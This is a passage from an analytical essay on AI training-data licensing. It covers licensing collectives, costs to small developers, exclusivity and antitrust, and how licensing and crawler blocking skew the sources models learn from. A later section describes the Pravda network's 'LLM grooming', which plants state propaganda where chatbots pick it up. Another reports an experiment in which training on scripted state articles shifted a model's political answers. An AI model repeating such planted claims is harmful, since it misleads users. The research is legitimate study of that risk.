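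The Internet Licensing Collective goes further and sells licences on its members' behalf. It began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective, with a standard that lets websites state their terms in a form crawlers can read. It is now a nonprofit of more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Yahoo, its first licensee, pays one fee to use all of the collective's content in its answer engine, Scout. The amount is secret, but Guaglione reports that the fee is a percentage of the licensee's revenue, and that the percentage rises as revenue grows. For example, a service earning $1 million might pay 5%, or $50,000, and one earning $1 billion might pay 15%, or $150 million.

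The collective divides the money by how the licensee uses each text and whether it credits the publisher. A publisher may earn less when its article is used to check a fact than when its election results are displayed with credit. The weekly could therefore join at little cost, without hiring a lawyer, and earn something whenever Scout used its reporting. According to Digiday, the collective planned to keep a cut. It hasn't announced how much.

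Yahoo's signature is weak evidence that other AI companies will follow, because Yahoo publishes news itself and was one of the standard's first supporters (RSL Collective, *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing*, 2025). Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimates that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. To get close to that share, the collective would have to be able to withhold text that OpenAI or Anthropic can't do without. People Inc., another early supporter, already licenses its magazines directly to OpenAI and Meta, so those two companies would still have the magazines if the collective refused them a licence.

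## Do licences shut smaller developers out?

OpenAI and Meta could do without a collective's catalogue because they have their own contracts. A start-up usually has none, and it would need trustworthy text as much as they would if the web became unreliable. Owners could charge more for that text than a start-up can afford, or refuse to sell it. Some lawyers also suspect that the large developers' payments make it harder for later developers to enter the market.

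### One fee, different numbers of users

Suppose a full set of licences costs $1 billion a year, whatever the developer's size. A developer with 500 million users pays $2 per user, and one with 10 million pays $100. If one user in 20 buys a $240 annual subscription, the average user brings in $12 a year. The large developer then earns $6 billion a year and can afford the licences, but the small one earns $120 million, about an eighth of their cost.

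However, owners can charge developers different prices. An owner who has sold text to OpenAI can supply another copy at almost no cost. At $2 per user, the small developer would pay $20 million, which is better for the owners than no sale. Abbott and Marar expect owners to sell to both large and small firms. The Internet Licensing Collective already charges a percentage of revenue, so a start-up with little revenue pays a small fee.

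The work of making a deal is harder to discount. The economist Christian Peukert notes that negotiating, auditing and integrating large content agreements takes specialized staff. If that work costs a developer $50,000 per contract, signing the 125 or so contracts that would cover America's main book and news publishers would cost $6.25 million, or about 1 cent per user for the large developer and 63 cents for the small one. This puts the small developer at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the fee itself could.

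Some contracts may also discourage discounts. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* says that clauses protecting early movers are among the most common terms. One such clause might promise the first buyer that nobody will later get a lower price. A publisher that receives $50 million a year from a large developer could then lose most of it by selling the same archive to a start-up for $1 million.

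Payment by use removes the fixed cost but adds a cost for each user. If a start-up pays 1 cent for each page its assistant fetches, a user whose questions require 1,000 paid pages a year costs it $10. A rival with flat-fee access, such as Meta's access to People Inc.'s magazines, pays nothing extra for the same user and can afford to give the service away.

### Licences and the cost of computing

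How much licence fees matter depends on what else a developer has to buy. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) cites an $11.9 billion contract that OpenAI signed in March 2025 with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. News Corp's licence to OpenAI, at about $250 million, was the largest content licence with a published price in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). That is about 2% of the CoreWeave contract.

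Licences would make up a much larger share of a leaner company's costs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly launched its chatbot in January 2025 on a few million dollars, but Barnett cites later analyses that put its total development and infrastructure costs at around $500 million. A licence of News Corp's size would have raised those costs by half, and all the text licences with published prices would have doubled them. Licences take up a larger share of spending as computing gets cheaper. If a new method cut everyone's computing costs by 90%, a start-up's licence bill could become its largest expense.

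No developer needs to buy every licence on the list, and a specialized one may need only a few. A start-up that makes a tool for tax lawyers can do without licences for recipes and sport.

Paying for all the writing they use would cost developers far more. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to hire people to write the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They assume 30 words a minute at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, or about a fifth of a cent per word. Even at that rate, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. It would cost more than a tenth of yearly revenue for eight of the ten organizations they examined, and more than a full year's revenue for three of them. They conclude that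 only the wealthiest companies could pay.

The estimate assumes a deliberately low wage. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, when its 15th edition actually cost $32 million. But the method also charges each developer the full cost of existing writing that all of them can share. Ten developers splitting the bill would each pay a tenth. The estimate is more useful as a measure of the unpaid work the models depend on than as a forecast of licence fees, which would be far lower because developers could turn to substitutes.

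### When an owner sells to only one developer

A start-up that can afford a licence may still be unable to get one because a rival has bought exclusive rights. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies its rivals an input they need or makes that input too expensive for them.

Suppose two developers want a news archive, and neither can earn anything from news answers without it. A developer that has the archive to itself earns 100. If both have it, they compete for the same users, cut their prices and earn 40 each. The owner can get up to 100 from one buyer but only 80 from two, so it sells to one. Bidding leads to the same result, because the first developer would pay up to 60 to keep the second out, the difference between 100 and 40, while the second would pay at most 40 to get in.

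Now suppose one developer makes an assistant for the general public and the other makes a tool for investors. They compete less, so each earns 60 when both have the archive. The owner can now earn 120 from two licences, against 100 from one. The first developer would pay only 40 to keep the second out, and the second would pay 60 to get in.

An exclusive licence is worth most when the buyers are close rivals and the text decides which product people choose. Training text rarely matters that much, because one more archive hardly changes a large model. If an archive adds 2 to a developer's earnings whether or not anyone else has it, the owner gets 4 from selling two licences and 2 from selling an exclusive one.

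This fits what is known about contracts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas recorded whether each of their 24 major deals was exclusive, and found only one exclusive text licence, News Corp's with OpenAI. The other two exclusive deals were the purchase of a stake in Scale AI and the takeover of a data-management company. Even the News Corp licence must have been exclusive only for a limited time or in limited respects, because Meta has since bought one too.

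The legal scholar Kristelia García takes the opposite view, arguing that the large deals are exclusive and give the biggest developers a "data moat". García names OpenAI's contracts with Reddit, the Associated Press, News Corp and Condé Nast, but all four have also signed with other developers, so the deals aren't exclusive. García is still right that start-ups can't bid for a nine-figure licence, but the obstacle there is the price.

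An owner can gain by selling to several buyers, as Reddit's accounts show. The $203 million in contracts Reddit had signed by early 2024 ran for two to three years, according to Quartz. If that figure includes Google's $60 million a year, Google accounts for $120 million to $180 million of it, and other buyers for the remaining $23 million to $83 million. To get an exclusive licence, Google would have had to cover the other buyers' share plus everything OpenAI later paid.

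The public record, however, covers only part of the market. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 public deals by June 2026. It quotes a former content dealmaker at Meta who thinks there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one, which would mean at least 4,500 private deals. A developer that bought text to keep it from rivals would have little reason to announce the deal.

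Contracts that aren't formally exclusive can also have much the same effect. Peukert mentions preferential terms, volume discounts and early access. For example, an assistant that gets election results an hour before its competitors has an exclusive product when people most want the results.

Developers that own their sources don't need a contract. Google decides who may train on YouTube, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, bought the social network X. Such an owner makes the same calculation as the news archive, except that it is also one of the two developers. It will license a rival only if the fee exceeds the profit it expects to lose. García adds that these companies also learn from their users' behaviour, which improves the service and attracts more users to learn from.

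Exclusive rights to open web pages are worth much less. If training is fair use, a rival can lawfully copy those pages even when another developer holds the exclusive licence. Exclusivity shuts rivals out only when the owner can also block their access to the text, with a login, a paywall or a network firm that recognizes their crawlers.

### Paying to raise rivals' costs

American developers have been buying licences while telling judges that they don't need them. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, find this puzzling, because the licences could weaken the developers' defence. Each deal helps to create a market for training licences, and a judge may count lost fees in that market as harm.

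Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that a large developer may still benefit from a legal duty to pay, because the duty would hurt its smaller rivals more. The large developers trained their first models without paying. Newcomers would have to pay from the start, or defend their copying before judges who have seen many licences. Even if the large developers had to pay for past copying, they could afford it and keep their existing models running in the meantime. Antitrust lawyers call the general strategy "raising rivals' costs".

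The theory has some historical support. Lemley and Noti-Victor describe how established music-streaming services spent almost a decade paying royalties they arguably didn't owe before Congress made the payments compulsory. In the Google Books case, by contrast, a court rejected a settlement that would have set up a licensing scheme, and Google later won on fair use.

They acknowledge that a developer may simply want certainty, and that any harm to its competitors may be a welcome side effect. They also disclose that Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending cases and used to represent Meta. Their advice that judges give such deals little weight would also help those companies.

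The theory that large developers sign licences to raise rivals' costs has a weakness, because the developer that pays may have to share the benefit with large competitors that don't. Suppose a large developer pays $50 million a year for a licence it doesn't need, and the resulting precedent drives out start-ups that would have taken $120 million a year from the large developers' profits. If it is the only large developer, it gains $70 million a year. If three large developers share the business equally, each gains $40 million from the start-ups' exit, so the one that paid for the licence loses $10 million overall. Raising rivals' costs in this way would therefore take either a dominant firm or some coordination.

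Some of the developers' conduct also suggests that they are not trying to establish that everyone must pay. A company with that aim would advertise its licences, but most prices are secret, and Stratton suspects that some licences are presented as access agreements. The precedents so far are also mixed. Two of the three trial judges who ruled in 2025 refused to count lost training fees.

The law might still change by accident and have the effect that Lemley and Noti-Victor fear. Shishene Jing, a lawyer who investigated the AI industry at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied to them in July 2026 that a stricter rule would rarely affect small developers, because nobody would sue them. A copyright suit over training costs about as much to bring against four engineers as against a $100 billion company, since it needs the same experts and the same search through the training data, but the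 payoff depends on what the defendant can pay. If a suit costs $10 million and has an even chance of success, a defendant that can pay $500 million is worth suing, because the expected award is $250 million. Against a start-up with $4 million in the bank, the expected award is $2 million, and the start-up will probably close before paying even that. Jing adds that a newspaper looks like a victim when it sues Google but like a bully when it sues a few engineers.

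Her main evidence is that the defendants are almost all rich companies, such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. She finds the same pattern in patent lawsuits, where firms that own patents only to enforce them prefer to sue companies with cash. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's cash holdings roughly doubles its odds of being sued. However, some of these firms pursue thousands of small businesses, because a template letter costs almost nothing to send.

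Copyright owners have also sued smaller AI developers. Barnett counts 37 American copyright suits against AI developers between 2020 and April 2025, 25 of them over text, and the defendants include Perplexity and Cohere, both far smaller than Google. The one 2025 ruling that counted harm to a market for training data went against Westlaw's small competitor, Ross Intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with Jing's prediction that owners will establish any such precedent against large defendants. An owner may sue a company that can't pay much if that company threatens the owner's main business.

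Investors might also hold back money from start-ups that nobody has sued. Jing replies that informed investors will know that copyright owners leave poor companies alone, and that any precedent would come from a suit against a rich one. Only the first reply meets the objection, because investors could still infer from a ruling against OpenAI that a start-up would have to pay once it had the money. Growth makes a company worth suing, so even if Jing is right, the cost may arrive just as a start-up becomes big enough to compete with the leading developers.

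Jing still sees two dangers. One is exclusive licences, which she thinks antitrust authorities should watch. The other is collective enforcement, which would make small claims cheap to bring. If a collective could bring a standard claim for $50,000, the start-up with $4 million in the bank would become worth suing. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of publishers and authors, already offers a voluntary collective licence for AI training, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). The Center could also be a start-up's easiest way to buy permission, so its effect on small developers depends mostly on what it charges them.

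### Fewer publishers and fewer developers

Peukert expects licensing to concentrate both sides of the market, because only the largest developers can afford many licences and only the largest text owners can negotiate them. Writers who see others paid for work like theirs may put their pages behind paywalls or write less, which shrinks the open web that small developers depend on. Small developers' models then get worse, some of these developers close, and the remaining ones can charge users more. With fewer buyers, the remaining developers can also pay publishers less when licences are renewed, so publishers that did well out of their first licences may come to regret them.

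Peukert uses an experiment on news recommendations to support the claim that developers need a steady supply of new data. Personalized recommendations lost their advantage within a day and a half without fresh data on what each reader had clicked. Clicks go stale much faster than articles, but the experiment suggests that small developers would be hurt by a lack of current text long before a lack of archived text.

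Abbott and Marar reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They regard the price of data as a capital cost like any other, which doesn't keep out a promising company if investors will fund it. By their count, 17 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, little more than a year after it had a commanding lead. OpenAI overtook much richer companies that had far more data about their users.

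But most of those laboratories got their text free from the open web, as Abbott and Marar's examples of GPT-3 and Grok illustrate. Their evidence shows that developers can enter when text is nearly free, but not whether they could if they had to pay for it. A long list of capable models also doesn't mean that customers are spread evenly among them. In the December 2025 figures they cite, ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use, Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. Those shares alone give a Herfindahl index of about 4,130, more than twice the threshold for high concentration. Licences can hardly have caused this concentration, since few developers had bought any when ChatGPT took its lead.

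Barnett's case against early antitrust action rests partly on contracts that leave both sides free to deal with other companies. Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's computing, yet OpenAI has licensed its chatbot to Apple and bought computing from Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI's competitors. Barnett's finding concerns money and computing rather than text, but it bears on licences because a start-up that can raise money from several large technology companies can pay for licences without belonging to any one of them. But Barnett also thinks ordinary venture capital may be too small and too cautious to launch a developer of large models. If so, the investors that Abbott and Marar count on are often the start-up's future competitors.

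Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj are more pessimistic in *Old Moats for New Models*. They argue that control of six assets, including non-public training data, computing power and users' feedback, should let a few companies dominate large models and leave start-ups to build applications on top. Their best hope was that a "rogue" giant would give its models away to weaken the others, and they had Meta in mind. Chinese companies have since largely taken over that role. They now make the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, though these models trail the strongest closed ones by some months.

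Open-weight models make licences less of a barrier to entry. Barnett notes that DeepSeek built one of its models partly from Meta's and Alibaba's models. A start-up that begins with a downloaded model inherits most of what that model learned from text, whoever paid for the text. The Norwegian researchers found that training Mistral 7B on publishers' books and newspapers barely improved it. A publisher could forbid buyers to release models trained on its text, but not every seller does, and the makers of the open German model Soofi S were able to license a press database. A downloaded model lacks news from after its training, so the start-up would still have to pay for grounding.

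Mid-sized developers are probably the most exposed. They train their own large models and have raised enough money to be worth suing, but they have too few users to spread a flat fee across. By March 2024, Mistral had raised $553 million and Cohere $435 million, according to Abbott and Marar. One licence at News Corp's price would have taken nearly half of Mistral's total and more than half of Cohere's.

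## Whose views do models absorb when text must be licensed?

Developers that can't afford licences train on text that nobody charges for, and richer developers add licensed text to it. Neither kind of text is a fair sample of what people think, and the two are biased in different directions.

Suppose three publishers write about the school closing. The weekly, whose reporter attended the meeting, blocks AI crawlers and waits for a licensing offer that never comes. A national newspaper mentions the town in a column about rural decline and licenses its archive to OpenAI. The property company that wants the building leaves its pages open to every crawler. Neither OpenAI's model nor a start-up's learns anything from the weekly. The start-up's model learns about the closing only from the property company, and OpenAI's learns about it from the property company and the columnist.

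Licensing therefore gives more weight to large commercial publishers. Blocking has the opposite effect, because careful publishers are the most likely to withdraw their text, which leaves relatively more from governments, companies and campaigners who are happy for anyone to copy theirs. How much either effect changes a model's answers depends on how the developer weights its sources, whose ratings it trusts and what it does in later training.

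### Which owners get offers

OpenAI's habit of signing one publisher per country has at least brought it deals with publishers in languages other than English. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* lists deals with *Le Monde* in France, Prisa Media in Spain and Schibsted in Scandinavia. According to Foundation Inc.'s *The Complete Guide to OpenAI Partnerships*, the company now has agreements with 21 media groups that publish in more than 20 languages.

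AI services use a much narrower range of licensed publishers. The *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) by OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell software to public-relations teams, matched 91 deals to 314 publisher websites and counted how often seven AI services cited those sites in June 2026. English-language publications received 88.7% of the citations, and five media groups received 69%. These are shares of citations, not of licensed words, and they partly reflect the languages users write in.

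A developer that signs only one partner per country can also end up with only one editorial line from each. If a country has a conservative and a liberal daily of similar size, a developer that signs only the larger one buys one side's choice of stories. Nobody has measured whether this changes the opinions expressed in a model's output.

At present, a publisher's reporting can end up in a model without a contract. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, report that no Canadian news organization had a deal comparable to the American and British ones, and that the major publishers were suing instead. They asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. When the leading models showed some knowledge of an event from before their training ended, 48% of their answers were accurate. For later events, where answers could only be guesses, accuracy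 was 7%. The knowledge could have come from wire services or Wikipedia as well as from Canadian newspapers, but it evidently got in without a licence. If developers lost access to the open web, their choice of licensing partners would matter much more.

### Which text stays free

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares the robots.txt files of news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with those of sites it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reliable ones refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reliable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

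Of the 3,971 sites that still worked, 17% were misinformation sites. If a crawler skipped every site that refuses any AI crawler, 2,018 sites would remain, and 31% of them would be misinformation sites. The 31% is an upper limit, because many sites refuse some AI crawlers and admit others. Both percentages are shares of sites, not pages.

Reliable and misinformation sites differ less in how often they block crawlers outright than in how often they ask them to stay away. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of the reliable sites and 9.8% of the misinformation sites blocked requests from two crawler names associated with Anthropic. Blocking removes recent text more effectively than old text, which survives in earlier snapshots and on sites that republish it.

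Pages from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, show a similar pattern over a longer period. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million such pages from FineWeb, the public training collection, and its multilingual counterpart. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets with independent editors, such as the BBC, from those that a government controls, such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

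State media as a whole supplied 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so the 93% figure doesn't imply a large volume of propaganda. Multiplying the shares gives the following rough estimates.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | Early 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.36% | 0.18% |
| Independent public media | 0.22% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share is about the same as in 2013 and half what it was in 2017. Independent broadcasters have nearly disappeared from the count. Li and colleagues attribute the latest change to publishers opting out of crawling, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold after mid-2024 while the number of controlled pages changed far less. The count excludes private newspapers, so it doesn't measure how much reliable news remains overall.

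State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 0.2% in Chinese, which has far more text of other kinds. Government-controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian, so about one Uyghur page in ten comes from such an outlet.

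Some small languages depend on independent public broadcasters instead. They supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, 6.8% in Māori and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic. If those broadcasters blocked AI crawlers, as many English-language ones seem to have done, models would lose some of the best text in languages that have few other publishers. The Norwegian experiment with newspapers suggests the loss would be noticeable.

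### A rater's criteria

The figures for both misinformation and state control depend on someone's labels, and a certifier of text would have to make the same kind of judgment. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This reclassified 58% of the American state media pages in English as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise that Li and colleagues report would be from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. A developer that accepted only independent outlets would have taken Voice of America's text one year and rejected it the next, including articles written long before the change. It would also reject Al Jazeera, because it has the same label as RT.

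Rules about bias exclude opinions more directly. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted a site as reliable only if the rater scored it highly for accuracy and placed it in the centre, slightly to the left or right, or in a pro-science category. That definition makes sense for comparing two clear groups, but as a purchasing rule it would exclude an accurate magazine whose politics are openly left-wing or right-wing.

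Many outlets have no rating. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, combined several rating services to rate 1,795 news sites that AI systems had cited, and found scores for 71.5% of them. A developer that required a score would exclude more than a quarter of the sites, regardless of their quality. The weekly would probably be excluded too, since raters have little reason to examine a newspaper that few people outside its town have heard of.

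### From training text to opinions

A developer's choice of training text affects a model's opinions only if the model picks up the views in that text. Shangbin Feng and colleagues found evidence of this in 2023, when they traced the political leanings of some models to the politics of their training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested the link on three families of open models. They drew large random samples from the training collections and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the main collections, only about 5% of documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones.

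The team then measured opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, in both the text and the models. It tested each model on 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, using 72 wordings and repeating each wording 30 times. The average correlation between the text's stance and the model's was 0.88.

The correlations are strong, but each rests on only eight issues. The collections also agree almost perfectly (0.96 on average), so there was no model trained on mostly right-leaning text for comparison. The result is consistent with models absorbing the opinions in their training text, but doesn't prove that they do. The similarity between collections suggests that adding a few licensed archives to a web crawl wouldn't reverse a model's political leaning, although it might strengthen or weaken particular opinions.

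Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, come closer to showing cause and effect. They first searched about 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open training collection, for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

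Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests that a developer who excluded state media by web address would miss most of the copies. The documents from those sites make up about 0.2% of the whole collection, close to the share of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues traced to state media sites in a different collection. The agreement is partly luck, because the two studies define their categories differently.

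Waight's team started with Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on relatively little Chinese. They trained copies of it further on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and ordinary web pages. All the copies then received the same training in English. In nearly 80% of comparisons, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles called the country a democracy.

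Nobody outside the companies can repeat this with a commercial model, so the team looked for signs of the same effect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, reading them in translation without knowing the original language of each. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on subjects unrelated to China. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, commercial models favoured a government more in its own language where the press was less free.

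GPT-3.5 is out of date, but Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated the tests on current models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. Newer models also completed state media phrases from memory much more often. The comparison between countries is still only a correlation, and people who write in a language may favour their government for other reasons.

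### Is licensed text too small a share to matter?

Any one newspaper archive is a tiny part of a general model's training text, but its influence on the model's opinions about a subject depends on its share of the text on that subject. Suppose a collection has a billion pages, of which 100,000 discuss a particular pension law, and a licensed newspaper adds 20,000 articles about it. The newspaper supplies 0.002% of the collection but one sixth of the text about the law. If the developer includes the archive five times, as developers sometimes do with sources they trust, the newspaper supplies half of the text about the law.

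That calculation doesn't measure influence. The 6,400 Chinese articles had a large effect on a model trained on little Chinese text. The same number of English articles on American politics would compete with far more text. The objection is therefore strong for subjects that thousands of outlets cover, but weak for narrow subjects and small languages, where a single licensed publisher could supply much of the text.

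### What later training changes

The later training that makes a model helpful and safe might shape its stated opinions more than any newspaper does. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after this training. They wrote 79 short disputes between two unnamed countries, such as one country shooting down the other's military plane after it crosses the border. They then filled in the names of pairs of real countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also asked the opposite question and swapped the countries' positions, so that a habit of picking the first answer wouldn't look like a preference.

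During later training, Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, went from nearly even odds that China was in the right to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western companies' models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese companies' models moved towards it. With only seven models, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight, though the size of the shifts makes chance a less likely explanation.

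Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias comes from later training. But they also note that a model that has only learned to continue text may hold a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out, which weakens their conclusion. Ceron and colleagues found that the opinions of the open model OLMo 3 already followed its training text before later training (a correlation of 0.91) and did so only slightly more closely afterwards (0.96). In Waight's experiment, the effect of the scripted articles persisted after later training.

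These results are compatible if later training has the most influence on subjects that the developer's own examples and instructions cover, and the original text has more influence on other subjects. OLMo 3's later training data leaned left more strongly than the web text did, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, but few of its documents were political. A developer can override whatever influence a publisher gains from a licence, because the developer alone chooses what the model learns in later training.

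### The Pravda network

Free text can also affect answers through grounding. One long dispute about this concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that relay Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites produce nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so human readers are probably not the target.

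In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning trying to plant falsehoods where language models will pick them up. NewsGuard could sell certificates to developers, so it stands to gain if they worry about their sources.

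Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In their own test that April, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one of several conflicting reports.

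Alyukov's team blames data voids, subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered. All 34 answers that cited the network came from ten narrow questions, five of them NewsGuard's. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims cited it. If the network had succeeded in changing the models themselves, its claims should have appeared in answers on broad subjects too. But 13 questions on one day is a small test, and chatbots have changed a great deal since.

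Both explanations can be right, as Lawfare argues, because someone can fill a void on purpose. The property company does this if it publishes fifty pages about the school's leaking roof when nobody else has written about the building. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting such gaps. In either case, the defence is a reliable report on the obscure subject. A publisher that withdraws its pages can create a void, and few developers would pay much to fill it.

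### Which outlets AI answers cite

Yang analysed 366,000 citations in conversations between users and 12 AI search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in spring 2025. News sites received 9% of the citations. Most of these went to a small number of outlets with left-leaning audiences, and few went to unreliable sites. The most-cited outlet differed by company, with Reuters first for OpenAI and the BBC for Perplexity. When users compared two answers, neither the politics nor the quality of the cited news significantly affected which one they preferred. Competition for users therefore gives AI companies little reason to broaden their sources.

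British figures show how much blocking and licensing might affect which news sources AI services use. For *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), IPPR put 100 news questions to four AI services. ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, which has a licence with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Tobitt's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (2026) reports that, on average, a single brand received 34% of each service's news citations.

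The BBC, which had tried to block AI companies, never appeared in ChatGPT or Gemini. Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the questions where they appeared, but publishers could hardly opt out of them at the time without hurting their place in search. Perplexity used the BBC in 36% of answers despite the block. The block therefore removed the country's most trusted news source from the services that respected it, with little effect on the others. The *Guardian* also came first in Gemini, at 53%, so its contract with OpenAI can't be the whole reason for its prominence.

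OtterlyAI and PressRanger tried to separate the effect of a licence from the effect of fame. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, and 45% more on the other services, where an OpenAI contract shouldn't help. Dividing 2.12 by 1.45 leaves an advantage of about 46% that the contract might explain. Publishers licensed by Google or Perplexity had no comparable advantage on those companies' own services.

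Even the 46% could arise because OpenAI chose partners that its search tool already favoured. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* warns about the same problem, since seven of the ten news sites cited most in its data were OpenAI partners. A clean test would follow publishers before and after signing and compare them with similar publishers that didn't sign.

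Small-language and regional news outlets do badly in AI answers even where licences play no part. In the Canadian tests, models repeatedly named or recommended the national broadcaster CBC and a few other national outlets. Regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver were almost absent, and the *Journal de Montréal*, one of Quebec's most widely read papers, got 48 mentions in about 18,000 answers. In Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that a system searching the open web never cited the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers. That count alone doesn't show whether RÚV was hard to reach or ranked low.

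Li and colleagues tested how a narrow choice of sources affects answers. They gave four models state media articles to read and asked them, in several languages, which country various disputed territories belong to. When a question in one language retrieved only that country's outlets, the answers differed more between languages than when the models read all the claimants' outlets together. Mixing the sources didn't make the answers more accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia. The models were from 2024, and state media are an extreme case. Still, an assistant that answered French questions mainly from one French newspaper and Spanish questions mainly from one Spanish newspaper could show a milder version of the same difference.

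So far, the opinions that licensed publishers contribute to AI answers are mostly about software, insurance and what to buy, not politics. In the OtterlyAI and PressRanger data, 58.8% of citations to those publishers were to best-product lists, buying guides and reviews, and 5.1% were to dated news articles.

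## What would other licensing rules change?

The weekly newspaper is missing from models' training text partly because of the rules under which developers get text today. Each owner sells or refuses alone, and no authority can force either side to make a deal. Legislators and judges could change who has to pay to train on text, who sets the fee and whether an owner may refuse.

Governments have four main options besides leaving the market to private deals. Under a voluntary collective licence, many owners let one body sell licences on their behalf. A statutory licence gives every developer a legal right to use the works for a regulated fee. An exception to copyright lets developers copy works for training without paying, in some versions only if the owner hasn't opted out. Governments can also pay for open collections that anyone may use. The effects in this table are predictions, and several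 depend on details discussed below.

| Rule | Rents | Small developers | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deals | Go mostly to large owners and sole suppliers | Rely on free text | Large publishers, plus whatever stays open |
| Voluntary collective licence | Rise if members stop selling separately | Need one contract instead of many | Members, including small ones |
| Statutory licence | Small if the fee only covers new work | Get the same rights as large ones | Nearly everything, including text whose owners would refuse |
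| Exception | Shift from copyright owners to whoever controls access | Copy open pages for free | Broad at first, narrower if writers stop or lock their pages |
| Exception with opt-out | Go to owners who opt out and then sell | Copy what remains for free | Missing many careful publishers |
| Public open collections | None on the text itself | Get the same text as everyone else | Whatever public bodies own, buy or commission |

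### Blanket licences in music

A bar owner can't negotiate with every songwriter whose music the bar plays, so ASCAP, a membership body of American songwriters and music publishers, offers a blanket licence. For one fee, the bar can play any song in ASCAP's catalogue as often as it likes. Streaming services usually pay a percentage of their revenue. ASCAP uses playlists and samples to work out what people have heard, deducts its costs and pays its members.

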